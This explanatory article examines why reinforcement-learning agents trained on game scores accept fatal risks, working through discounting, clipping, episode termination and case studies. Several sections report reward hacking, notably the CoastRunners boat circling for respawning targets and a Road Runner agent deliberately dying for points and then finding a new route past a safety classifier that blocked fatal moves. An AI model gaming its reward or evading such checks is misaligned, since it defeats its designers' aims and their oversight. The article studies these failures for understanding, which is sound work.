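# Using Game Score as a Reinforcement-Learning Reward: Why Agents Chase Points and Neglect the Risk of Dying

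## How an agent is trained on a game's score

*Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that walk up to a monster in the arcade-style game GoldDigger to attack it for points, but can die before they strike. The agents learned the game through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent is a program that acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to more reward.

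A designer has to choose the reward, and it rarely captures everything the designer cares about. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot. Its designer wants a clean house with everything in its place, but the reward counts only visible clutter, so hiding things in the wrong cabinets earns the same reward as tidying. A measurable reward that stands in for the designer's real aim is called a proxy reward, and in video games the usual proxy is the score.

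### States, returns and the end of an episode

Much of the research on game-playing agents uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that connects learning programs to these games and is still among the most used test platforms in the field.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes the usual setup. At each step, the agent receives the state, a stack of the last four screen images passed to it, and picks an action from at most 18 combinations of joystick position and fire button. The console emulator repeats that action for four frames, then returns a new image and a reward. At 60 frames per second, the agent makes 15 decisions per second. It chooses according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action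 in every state. An episode is one run of play from a fresh start to an end point, normally the loss of the last life.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose an agent collects 10 points on the first step, nothing on the second and 100 on the third, and the episode then ends. With γ = 0.99 the return is 10 + 0 + 0.9801 × 100 = 108.01. With γ = 0.9 it is 91. If the character dies right after the first step, the return is 10, whatever the value of γ. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

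Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a neural network could learn such a policy from the screen alone. Their Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates, for each action, the return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. Training moves the estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. When the episode ends, there is no next state to estimate, so the target is the reward alone. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, write the same rule by setting γ to zero at terminal states, where the episode is over.

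Unless the game deducts points for dying, death affects the calculation only by ending the episode. The learning rule is the same whether an episode ends in death or victory. Other algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated values, but they also aim for a high average return.

### Why researchers use the score

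Mnih and colleagues set the reward at each step to the change in the game score. If the score goes from 1,250 to 1,350 during a step, the reward is 100, and if the score doesn't change, the reward is 0. The sum of this score reward over an episode, without discounting, equals the final score.

A game's score is a convenient reward because the emulator already holds it, so nobody has to watch the play and grade it. In many games points also come often, so a new agent pressing buttons more or less at random will score within seconds and have something to learn from. The same definition of reward works for every game. Mnih and colleagues trained on seven Atari games with the same network and settings, which would have been much harder with a hand-written reward for each. Researchers can also compare an agent's score with a human tester's and track progress across dozens of games.

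The score also comes from outside the laboratory. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) counts the independent development of Atari games as a strength because it keeps out experimenter's bias. Castro adds that independent design helps to avoid faulty reward functions. This is partly right, since the games' designers did not write the scoring to make learning algorithms look good. But they wrote it for people, who bring their own idea of what the game is about. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal.

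Rewarding wins instead of score works well enough in chess, where every game ends in a result. But in many video games a beginner almost never wins, and an agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. For example, Hu and colleagues report that in the 2020 round of a general video game playing competition, an agent that chose its actions at random won 4 of its 180 runs across three games. Their own DQN agents began training with fully random play, so a reward for wins alone would have given them very little to learn from.

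WaterPuzzle, one of the three games, shows the same problem even though its rewards are slightly more frequent. The character must fetch a key in a maze and take it to a door, and the game gives one reward for the key and one for the door. Hu and colleagues call it extremely easy for people. Yet their agents trained with DQN and with A2C, another standard algorithm, rarely won, and no trained agent scored any points on one of the unseen levels. Scarce reward probably doesn't fully explain that last result. Some agents did learn to win on the training levels, and Hu and colleagues suspect that these agents had just learned the path through one particular maze.

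### Settings that affect what the agent learns about death

Researchers seldom train an agent on the raw score alone. They adjust the reward, decide what ends an episode and choose a discount factor, and each choice changes how dying affects the agent's training. Several of these settings date back to DQN.

Reward clipping limits every reward to the range from -1 to +1 before training. Mnih and colleagues introduced it in 2013 because the scale of scores varies so much from game to game. They turned every gain into +1 and every loss into -1, and left zeros unchanged. This let them use a single learning rate, the setting that governs how large each correction to the network is, for all the games. They noted at the time that clipping prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where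 eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost earns at least 100, but a clipped agent receives +1 for either. The paper tested a method that rescales what the network learns, so that clipping becomes unnecessary.

Clipping is still the norm. Castro lists it as the default in the software libraries that most researchers use for Atari work. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) follows the usual practice of training on clipped rewards and reporting the raw game score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes clipping as often acceptable for learning robust behaviour but not the same as optimising the original score. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) is an exception, reporting Atari experiments with clipping switched off.

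Researchers differ much more in how they handle lost lives. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and losing one usually doesn't lower the score. Play soon resumes, and the player can keep earning points. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent therefore has difficulty learning that a lost life matters if the episode ends only at game over. The 2015 version of DQN addressed this by ending the training episode whenever a life was lost, although its test episodes still ran for the whole game. Under the learning rule above, losing any life then cuts off all future reward, just as losing the last one does.

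Machado and colleagues grant that ending the episode at each lost life could teach an agent to avoid dying, but they recommend against it. The life counter is game-specific information, which they wanted to keep to a minimum in tests of general ability, and earlier work had found that the convention could lower an agent's performance. They advised ending episodes only at game over, but the field did not converge on this. Among the libraries that Castro compares, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL end the episode at a lost life by default, while Gymnasium and Dopamine do not. Castro ran DQN both ways and found that the choice could change its results a great deal. Two studies that both report training "on Atari" may therefore have taught their agents quite different things about death, and a reader has to check the appendix to see which setting each used.

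Time limits also end episodes, though they matter less. The Arcade Learning Environment stops an episode after 108,000 frames by default, which is half an hour of play, and Panahi and colleagues kept that limit in 2026. The games in the competition were far shorter, with a usual maximum of 2,000 game ticks. The character may be healthy when time runs out, but if the training code records the cutoff as a terminal state, the learning rule treats it the same as a death.

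Training also needs an element of chance, because the original Atari games are deterministic. The same actions from the same start always produce the same result, so an agent can memorise a sequence that passes close to an enemy and repeat it without risk. Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% probability at every frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. When they tested this on an algorithm that memorises good sequences, its average score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308. The score of DQN, which responds to what is on the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Sticky actions are now standard. They also make some previously safe positions dangerous. In Q*bert, where one wrong hop takes the character off a pyramid and costs a life, a sensible agent has to stop pressing the joystick before it lands near the edge,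 in case the hop is repeated.

The last setting is the discount factor, γ, which is usually 0.99. Hu and colleagues used this value, and *Relative Value Learning* (2026) uses it for all 49 of its Atari games. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* raised it to 0.995. Because steps are short, both values discount rewards heavily within seconds. At 15 decisions a second, γ = 0.99 halves the weight of a reward about every 4.6 seconds, so 100 points a minute away count for roughly a hundredth of a point. With γ = 0.995, the weight halves about every 9 seconds.

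*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives good reasons for discounting this steeply. A discount factor expresses a preference for earlier reward, allows for episodes that may end at an unknown time, and reduces the errors that distant rewards bring into the estimates. Training can also become slow and unstable when γ is too close to 1. The paper adds that researchers tend to treat γ as a technical parameter and overlook its effect on the learned policy. That criticism is fair here, since both discounting and clipping change what an agent stands to lose by dying. Machado and colleagues observe that agents generally play better when they train on discounted reward, even though researchers judge them on the undiscounted score. Castro recommends that papers state the discount factors used in both training and evaluation.

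### Points, survival and winning

A person playing a video game may want to score points, stay alive, or win. Arcade designers mostly made these goals align, since a dead character scores nothing and progress usually earns points. The goals can still diverge, as they do in Ms. Pac-Man. The player steers through a maze eating pellets while ghosts give chase. The player loses a life by touching a ghost, except for a few seconds after eating a power pill, when the player can eat the ghosts. Clearing all the pellets opens the next maze. The game has no final victory, so clearing mazes is the closest thing to winning.

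Suppose one pellet is left nearby, and a ghost farther away will be edible for only a little longer. The ghost is worth at least 100 points and the pellet 25, so a player who wants points has reason to chase the ghost, while one who wants to clear the maze takes the pellet. If the last pellet instead lies in a corridor between two dangerous ghosts, a player who wants only to survive has reason to circle at a safe distance for as long as possible, without scoring or clearing the maze. The score reward gives some weight to clearing the maze, because a new maze is full of new pellets, but the later those points arrive, the more they are discounted.

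How closely points track survival depends on how the game is scored. TreasureKeeper, the third game in the 2020 competition, gives a reward every 100 ticks, so an agent that stays alive longer scores more. But the agent wins only if the treasure chests also survive the monsters. Hu and colleagues note that an agent may learn to keep itself out of danger and still lose because a monster reaches a chest.

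Ranking by points can also give a different result from ranking by wins across a whole tournament. The competition awarded places on each level by average score and considered wins only afterwards. At one of its 2019 events, the entry with the most wins, 14 in 180 runs, finished last of three, behind an agent that acted at random and won once.

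## What death costs an agent that counts only points

In GoldDigger, the character earns points by collecting jewels and killing monsters, and loses the game if it collides with a monster. The rules that Hu and colleagues list deduct no points for the collision. But a dead character collects no more jewels, so an agent trained on the score still loses the return it would have earned by staying alive. This return is its continuation value, V.

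In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) defined death as the moment after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They proved that, for an agent that maximises its average return, dying is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and that always gives zero reward. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows how its environment works will therefore avoid an action that is certain to kill it, as long as some other action leads to any reward. The theorem does not cover actions that kill only some of the time, as most dangers in video games do.

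### The break-even death risk

Suppose the agent can attack a monster. With probability p the attack kills the character, and the agent earns nothing more. Otherwise it earns g points and goes on to collect V from the next step onward, which is worth γV now. If it declines, it earns nothing on this step and also goes on to collect V. Attacking gives the higher average return when

(1 − p)(g + γV) > γV

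Solving for p gives the break-even death risk:

p* = g / (g + γV)

The agent does better by attacking if the chance of dying, p, is below p*, and by declining if it is above. This rule assumes that the character must survive to earn the points. If the game awards them even when the attack is fatal, attacking is better whenever p is below g/(γV), so if the prize g is larger than γV, attacking is better even when death is certain.

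An invented level with 1,500 steps left, or 100 seconds at 15 decisions a second, shows how large these risks can be. The agent finds a one-point jewel every ten steps on average, so it can expect 150 more points. Killing a monster earns 5 points. Without discounting, V is 150 and p* is 5/155, or about 3%. This is the right answer for a player who wants the highest average final score, since the attack risks 150 points to gain 5.

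With γ = 0.99, V is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² and so on, or about 10. Then p* is 5/(5 + 9.9), or about 34%. Discounting alone raises the accepted risk tenfold. The 5 points for the monster arrive at once, so they aren't discounted, but most of the jewels come so much later that they lose nearly all their value. The last 1,000 steps hold 100 of the 150 points but add less than 0.07 to V.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes how γ can be read as the probability at each step that the episode continues. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the future as an undiscounted player would if every step carried a 1% chance of death, whatever the player did. That player would last about 100 steps on average, less than seven seconds, and so would have only about 10 points to lose. The agent therefore takes risks as if it faced this hazard, even though the invented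 level doesn't contain it.

Discounting can lower the score that the agent is supposed to raise. If an attack carries a 30% chance of death, its discounted return is 0.7 × 14.9, or about 10.4, against 9.9 for declining, so training favours the attack. But the average final score after attacking is 0.7 × 155, or 108.5, against 150 for declining. Some reckless play may therefore come from the discount factor, even when the score measures exactly what the designer wants.

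A higher γ makes the agent more cautious. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) trained Atari agents with γ = 0.999. Compared with γ = 0.99, this extends the planning horizon from about 100 steps to about 1,000 and lowers p* in the example to 6%. Until then, 0.99 had been the highest value that worked reliably across all the games, so they had to add a term to the training objective to keep learning stable.

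*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect more self-preservation as γ approaches 1. The paper proved that when agents are judged on their long-run average reward, the best policies tend to avoid terminal states, because ending the game rules out every other long-run outcome. It left the link to the best policies at γ just below 1 for future work. The result also covers most reward functions, not all of them, so a designer can't use it to predict how much risk a particular score will encourage.

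*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends a version of the break-even calculation as a general check on rewards. The designer picks a safe default and a gamble, then calculates the chance of failure at which the two have the same expected reward. One of the paper's examples is a game character that can finish a level immediately or try for more points and risk dying when time runs out.

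The paper applied the check to nine published rewards for self-driving cars, with staying parked as the default and a crash halfway through the trip as the failure. Under seven of them, even a certain crash scored higher than staying parked. Even the most cautious reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Still, experienced researchers can evidently write a reward without noticing how much risk it allows.

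### Lives, time limits and returning points

A spare life makes death much cheaper. If the game goes on after a death, the agent loses only the difference between its prospects before and after. Writing W for the continuation value after the character comes back, the break-even risk becomes

p* = g / (g + γ(V − W))

Suppose the character in the example returns one second after dying, with the clock still running and plenty of lives left. The agent loses 15 steps of jewel collecting, worth 1.5 points, and p* rises to about 77%. Discounting hardly matters because the whole loss occurs within that second. On the last life, dying again loses the agent the full V.

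The 2015 version of DQN ended the training episode at every lost life. This sets W to zero, so the agent learns as if each lost life ended all future scoring. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) compares agents trained with and without this rule on two games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the agent trained with the rule improved much faster. The other reached similar scores about halfway through training, though less consistently. In Seaquest, a busier game with longer episodes, the agent trained with the rule scored higher throughout.

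Under this setting, losing a life reduces the agent's expected return by γV, so with γ = 0.99 the agent in the example still accepts a 34% chance of losing a life for 5 points. Roderick and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that the setting tells the agent to avoid losing a life "at all costs".

Ending the training episode whenever the agent loses a life can also penalize death too heavily. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software library for this kind of research, found that this setting improved results in some of the simpler games. It attributes the harm in other games to the agent's inability to learn the true consequences of losing a life. An agent with lives to spare may then avoid risks that would raise its score over the whole game. Some researchers treat a lost life as terminal for learning but let play continue, so the agent still sees the later parts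 of the game. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compared agents trained with and without information about lost lives and concluded that their scores are not comparable.

Under a time limit, an agent loses fewer points by dying later, because it has less time left to earn them. The table gives p* for the same 5-point attack, assuming the agent still collects 0.1 points a step from jewels and has no spare lives.

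| Steps left | No discounting | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3% | 6% | 34% |
| 500 | 9% | 11% | 34% |
| 100 | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| 10 | 83% | 83% | 84% |

When there are no points left to collect, V is zero and p* is 100%, since any chance of 5 points is better than none. The table also shows how short-sighted an agent with γ = 0.99 is. With 1,500 steps left, it accepts about the same risk as an undiscounted agent with 100 steps left.

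An agent can follow this pattern only if it can tell how much time is left. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* with a driving task, in which a car stuck in a queue must reach an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. One place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better, because a collision and running out of time both earn nothing. Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to match their overtaking to the time and distance left. Those without it settled on fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves, which varied from one training run to another.

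The same paper reports that a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward as time ran out, gaining a little distance before it fell. If the time limit is only a training convenience, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the final state to the return when time runs out, instead of treating that value as zero. Real falls still count as terminal. A robot trained this way in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

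An agent loses more by dying when rewards reappear, because the points never run out while the character lives. If the jewels in the example kept returning up to the usual half-hour limit on Atari games, the agent could keep collecting for 27,000 steps. Without discounting, V would be 2,700 and p* about 0.2%. With γ = 0.99, V would still be 10 and p* still 34%, because the extra jewels are so far in the future that discounting makes them nearly worthless.

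Reappearing monsters have a different effect because the agent faces the same gamble repeatedly. Suppose a monster worth 5 points appears every 100 steps, and each attack has a 30% chance of killing the agent. With γ = 0.99, the best policy is to attack every time. Over the 1,500 steps, the agent has 15 chances to attack, and it survives all of them less than 1% of the time. Its average final score is about 35 points, compared with 150 for an agent that ignores the monsters.

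### Mistaken estimates and deaths that pay

The agent acts on its estimate of V, which may be wrong. If the true V in the discounted example is 10 but the network estimates 1, the risk the agent accepts rises from 34% to 83%. An overestimate makes it too cautious. Early in training, a low estimate may be accurate, because V depends on how the agent plays from then on and an unskilled agent soon dies. It then loses few future points by dying, so training does less to teach it to survive.

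Roderick and colleagues compared a good and a bad DQN network from late in training on the same moments of Breakout. When the ball was about to drop past the paddle, the networks' value estimates clearly separated the move that would save it from the others. When the ball was farther away and any move was still safe, the estimates were nearly equal, so a small error could change the choice, and the two networks chose differently. This is one illustration from one game, but it suggests that agents learn about imminent death more easily than about a danger further ahead.

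Dying can also gain the agent points. Suppose the character has taken the easy jewels and can expect only 2 more points by going on, but after dying it would restart the level with 10 points within reach. In the formula for spare lives, V is then 2 and W is 10. Dying is worth about 8 points, more than the monster, so the agent does best to get killed as soon as possible. Agents in the Atari game Road Runner, described in the next section, found a situation in which the best policy was to lose a life, although Roderick and colleagues thought such a situation was hard to imagine.

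Negative rewards can have the same effect without a restart. Martin and colleagues proved that if every reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment will take an action that is certain to kill it whenever one is available, because death gives a reward of zero, which is better than any future it could have. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in a task that never ends, but it can reverse the agent's behaviour in a task with death. If a designer subtracted 0.2 from the reward at each step of the example, perhaps to hurry the agent along, collecting jewels would average −0.1 a step. V would be about −10, and the agent would do best to die at once.

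### How clipping changes the price

Reward clipping, which limits every reward to the range from −1 to +1, changes both sides of the gamble. In the example, it reduces the monster's value from 5 points to 1 but leaves the one-point jewels unchanged, so with γ = 0.99, p* falls from 34% to 9%. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* reports this kind of change in Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points. An agent trained on clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, while one trained on the full scores hunted them.

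Clipping can also make an agent less careful, because it may shrink the future rewards that make survival valuable. Suppose the jewels in the example were worth 10 points each and turned up every 100 steps. The average would still be 0.1 points a step, but clipping each jewel to 1 point would cut V from 10 to 1. Even with the monster's prize also reduced to 1, p* would rise from 34% to about 50%.

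Clipping effectively rewards the agent for scoring often, regardless of how many points it gains each time. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) finds that this suits the design of many Atari games and tends to give good results overall.

Several later agents nevertheless avoid clipping. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the main alternative is to keep the rewards and compress the estimated returns, as Pohlen and colleagues did with a function that grows roughly like a square root. They proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged in games without chance. In a gamble, however, the compression makes the agent more cautious, because it shrinks the larger return from a successful attack proportionally more than the return from declining to attack. Applying their function to the example with γ = 0.99 lowers p* from 34% to about 23%.

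Clipping also caps any penalty. If a designer subtracts 100 points for dying and the training code then clips the rewards, the agent receives −1. In the clipped version of the example, with one-point jewels, this penalty lowers p* only from 9.2% to 8.4%. A later section discusses how large a penalty should be, but making it larger than one point has no effect if it is then clipped.

### How the need to survive changes risk-taking

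The examples so far involve a fixed supply of points and a single gamble. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses a more general problem, in which an agent's gains and losses also decide whether it survives. The agent has a budget and a fixed number of rounds. In each round it chooses an action with known odds, and the resulting reward raises or lowers the budget. If the budget reaches zero, the process stops. The agent can't lose more than it has, so a loss of 100 takes only 10 from a budget of 10. The paper calls this limited liability.

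One of its examples is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's remaining patience. Asking the user for more detail always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extreme answer earns 10 with 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. The moderate answer is therefore best on average. But with one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant can lose only 10, so it picks the extreme answer, which now averages 9 while the moderate answer averages 8.

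The formal results describe how this choice depends on the budget and the number of rounds left:

- With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest average reward. A budget that can absorb the worst possible loss in every remaining round is sufficient, so the amount needed falls as the end approaches.
- With a small budget and many rounds left, it tends to pick the action most likely to keep it alive, even if that action pays less.
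- With a small budget and few rounds left, it picks the action with the best average gain, ignoring how bad the losses could be.

The paper's condition for the cautious behaviour is that the safest action must improve the chance of surviving the round by at least (ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max. Here ε is the largest immediate reward that the agent gives up by playing safe, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest future values across all possible budgets. As the number of rounds grows, v_max should grow faster than the other terms, so a small improvement in survival becomes enough. The paper's argument for this last step is informal and applies to typical rewards.

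These results match the break-even rule, in which a large V makes an agent cautious and a small V makes it reckless. In both cases the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it maximises its average return, and its apparent preference for safety or danger comes from the rule that ends the process. The main difference is that the agent in the paper also risks losing its budget, whereas a game character usually keeps the points it has already scored, so a high score gives an agent trained on points no extra reason to be careful.

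Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a small version of the problem. The player starts with $1 and each round can either take a certain $1 or toss a coin to win or lose $10. Going broke ends the game. Over three rounds, the best first move is the coin, which leads to an average final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. Over ten rounds, the best first move is the certain dollar. In the three-round game, three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose the coin when told to think at length and the certain dollar when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose the certain dollar. In the ten-round game, all five models chose the certain dollar.

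The paper presents this as an illustration without statistical weight, and the transcripts support that caution. In the long game, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right answer with a calculation that left out limited liability. The same calculation would have favored the certain dollar in the short game too, so the model's change of answer is weak evidence that it weighed survival against the number of rounds.

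An agent may not act as its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, would want, for two reasons. The principal may have to bear losses beyond the agent's budget, as when a company goes bankrupt and its owner still owes the debts. The principal may also care about a longer period than the agent plans for, so an agent that plans only a few rounds ahead may gamble where its principal would want it to avoid the risk. Steep discounting creates a similar mismatch in video games, because the agent ignores most of the points that count towards its final score.

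Increasing the penalty for a fatal outcome doesn't help in the paper's model, because the agent already loses everything it has. The designer has to make a safe alternative more rewarding instead, which is sure to work only if some available action can't lead to the fatal outcome. This limit doesn't apply to most video games, where the score is not a budget and a designer can add a separate negative reward for dying. The agent receives the full penalty unless the training code clips it.

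## Games in which agents died or took damage for points

According to the break-even calculation, an agent trained on the score will risk its character's life when points are close at hand. Evidence from real games is harder to interpret because a final score rarely shows why a character died.

### GoldDigger

*Local Forward Model Learning for GVGAI Games* (Dockhorn and Lucas, 2020) describes GoldDigger's rules more fully. The character walks around a grid of tiles with a shovel while several monsters wander at random. It can use the shovel on the tile in front of it to dig away dirt, collect a gold coin or diamond, or kill a monster. A key opens treasure chests, but some chests are traps that turn into monsters. The player wins by collecting every coin, diamond and chest.

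The shovel reaches only the next tile, so the character has to stand beside a monster to attack it. If the character is facing the wrong way, the first press of a direction key only turns it around, and the monster can move while it turns. If a monster moves one tile in a random direction on every tick, each tick the character spends turning or waiting beside it carries a 25% chance of death. In the invented level of the previous section, an agent with γ = 0.99 would take that risk for a 5-point monster, but an agent that did not discount would not.

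Hu and colleagues trained agents with PPO, A2C and DQN for one million steps per game, with γ = 0.99. Training switched at random between two levels. Each agent then played 20 games on every level. The table gives results for Level-0, a training level with a maximum score of 167. The trained agents in the table received both a view of the whole level and a view of the character's surroundings. OLETS is a planning program that tries out moves in a simulation of the game before it acts.

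| Agent | Average score and standard deviation | Lowest | Highest | Wins in 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 164.2 ± 0.9 | 162 | 166 | 20 |
| A2C | 149.6 ± 3.6 | 145 | 159 | 0 |
| DQN | 129.1 ± 44.3 | 23 | 159 | 0 |
| PPO | 90.1 ± 67.8 | −5 | 152 | 0 |
| Random moves | 3.8 ± 11.9 | −5 | 42 | 0 |

The PPO agent played either well or very badly. For scores between −5 and 152, a standard deviation of 67.8 is close to the largest possible, so most games must have ended near one of those two scores. For example, twelve games at 152 and eight at −5 would average 89.

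Hu and colleagues suggest that some of the low scores came from failed attacks on monsters. They think agents trained directly on the score may "ignore the risk of being killed". "Ignore" is too strong, because the agents still count the loss of future points, though at a discount. Hu and colleagues did not test this possible explanation by training the same agents on a different reward, and they do not report how many characters died while attacking.

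Death may also deduct points directly, despite the listed rules, because many games ended at exactly −5. Level-2 is a copy of Level-0 with an added wall, and the DQN agent tended to get stuck in a corner there. Its scores ranged from −5 to 0, with an average of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.2. Fifteen games at 0 and five at −5 would produce those figures. An agent stuck in a corner is unlikely to open a trapped chest, so it probably lost the 5 points by colliding with something. Other events must deduct points too, because a collision ends the game and the lowest possible scores are −20 to −30, depending on the level. Five points is a small penalty on a level worth 167.

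If this reading is right, monsters killed the character in those five games while it was stuck and scoring nothing, so the agent was hardly risking death for points. Results from TreasureKeeper, where the player cannot attack monsters, also suggest that agents can lose early even when they have no points to gain by taking that risk. The PPO agent with both views won only 5 of its 20 games on the first level, although some losses may have come from monsters reaching the treasure.

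Random moves may explain other deaths in GoldDigger. Hu and colleagues tested each DQN network with two methods: always taking the action with the highest estimated value, and choosing at random with higher-valued actions more likely. On Level-4, which joins halves of the two training levels, the same network scored between 26 and 116 with the first method and between −5 and 189 with the second. The averages were similar, at 99.4 and 92.4. The random choices probably freed the character when it would have got stuck, but they also seem to have led it into monsters. PPO learns a probability for each action, so random moves may also explain some of its worst games.

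The A2C agent shows that training on the score does not always lead to early death. It had the same reward and discount factor as the PPO agent but never scored below 145 on Level-0. It won none of its 20 games, but its best score was only 3 points below OLETS's lowest winning score, so it may have missed only a jewel or two. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether its character eventually died or ran out of time. The agent did much worse on Level-2, where the added wall cut its average score to −1.0.

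OLETS won all 20 games on Level-0, so a player that can look ahead can clear the level safely. Looking ahead works much less well when the predictions are poor. Dockhorn and Lucas built an agent that learned to predict the game's next state and used those predictions to plan its moves. They added 1,000 to the reward for profitable moves and subtracted 1,000 for moves that lost the game. Across their games, they observed that this helped the agent avoid situations in which it expected to lose. In GoldDigger, however, it averaged only 7.45 points on Level-0, against 4.8 for random play in their comparison. Even a heavy penalty is of little use when an agent cannot tell which moves are dangerous, and this one could not predict the monsters' random movements well. It also failed to learn that collecting jewels was worthwhile.

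### Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, the Coyote chases a bird controlled by the player. The bird earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out, and it loses a life if it touches the Coyote. On Level 1 it can easily avoid this by running away. But *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to run into the Coyote at a precise moment, because dying then earned them more points.

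An agent near the end of Level 1 can go on to Level 2, where it has had little practice and scores poorly. If it dies at the right moment instead, the game sends it back to repeat part of Level 1, where it already knows how to collect points. In the terms of the previous section, its continuation value is higher after losing the life (W) than if it stays alive (V). Each repeat uses up a life, so the agent can gain points this way only while it has lives to spare.

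Saunders and colleagues call this behaviour a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score even though a very different policy would raise it. Level 2 takes a long time to master, and an agent that keeps returning to Level 1 gets little practice at it, so V stays low and the agent still scores more by dying. They add that a human player would never get stuck this way. A person usually wants to see the next level and would put up with a few bad attempts at it.

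Many of the deaths in Road Runner were probably plain failures rather than part of this trick. Agents without human supervision died on Level 1 about once every 200 frames, and more than 10,000 times in total. Saunders and colleagues say that these agents never became good enough to learn to avoid the Coyote. Comparing deaths with reward helps separate failures from the trick. In one training run, the death rate rose briefly several times while the reward fell, as one would expect from bad play. Later the agent discovered the trick, and from then on it died often because dying raised its reward.

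That run also shows how strongly the score favoured dying. Saunders and colleagues had trained a classifier to recognise and block actions that would soon kill the character on Level 1. It stopped the usual version of the trick, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The classifier had probably seen too few images of that position to recognise the danger. The death rate then climbed almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

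The evidence that the incentives were at fault is stronger here than in GoldDigger, because the agent found a second way to die when it could no longer use the first. The incentive to die also depends on the training settings. Saunders and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which discounts the points on later levels to almost nothing for an agent still on Level 1. Their Road Runner agent also learned from what happened after each lost life. If training episodes had ended at the first death, as in the 2015 version of DQN, W would have been zero and the agent would have gained nothing by dying.

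### CoastRunners

The best-known example of an agent damaging itself for points comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people who play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would still reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal set of tests for learning algorithms.

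The trained agent did not finish the race. It found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared soon after the boat knocked them over, and it steered in a large circle to reach each target just as it came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and travelled the wrong way around the track. The agent still scored 20% more than human players on average, so its scores alone would have made it look like a slightly better racer than a person.

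Steep discounting cannot fully explain this behaviour. OpenAI reports that circling earned more points than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so even an agent that gave distant points their full weight would have had reason to stay in the lagoon.

OpenAI mentions no loss of points from fires or collisions, and the boat could continue its circuit. If damage neither lowers the score nor ends the game, the agent loses only the time it takes to recover. The fire therefore doesn't show that the agent accepted a high risk of death. A person might steer away from other boats because a crash looks bad or could lose them the race, but the score reward gave the agent neither reason.

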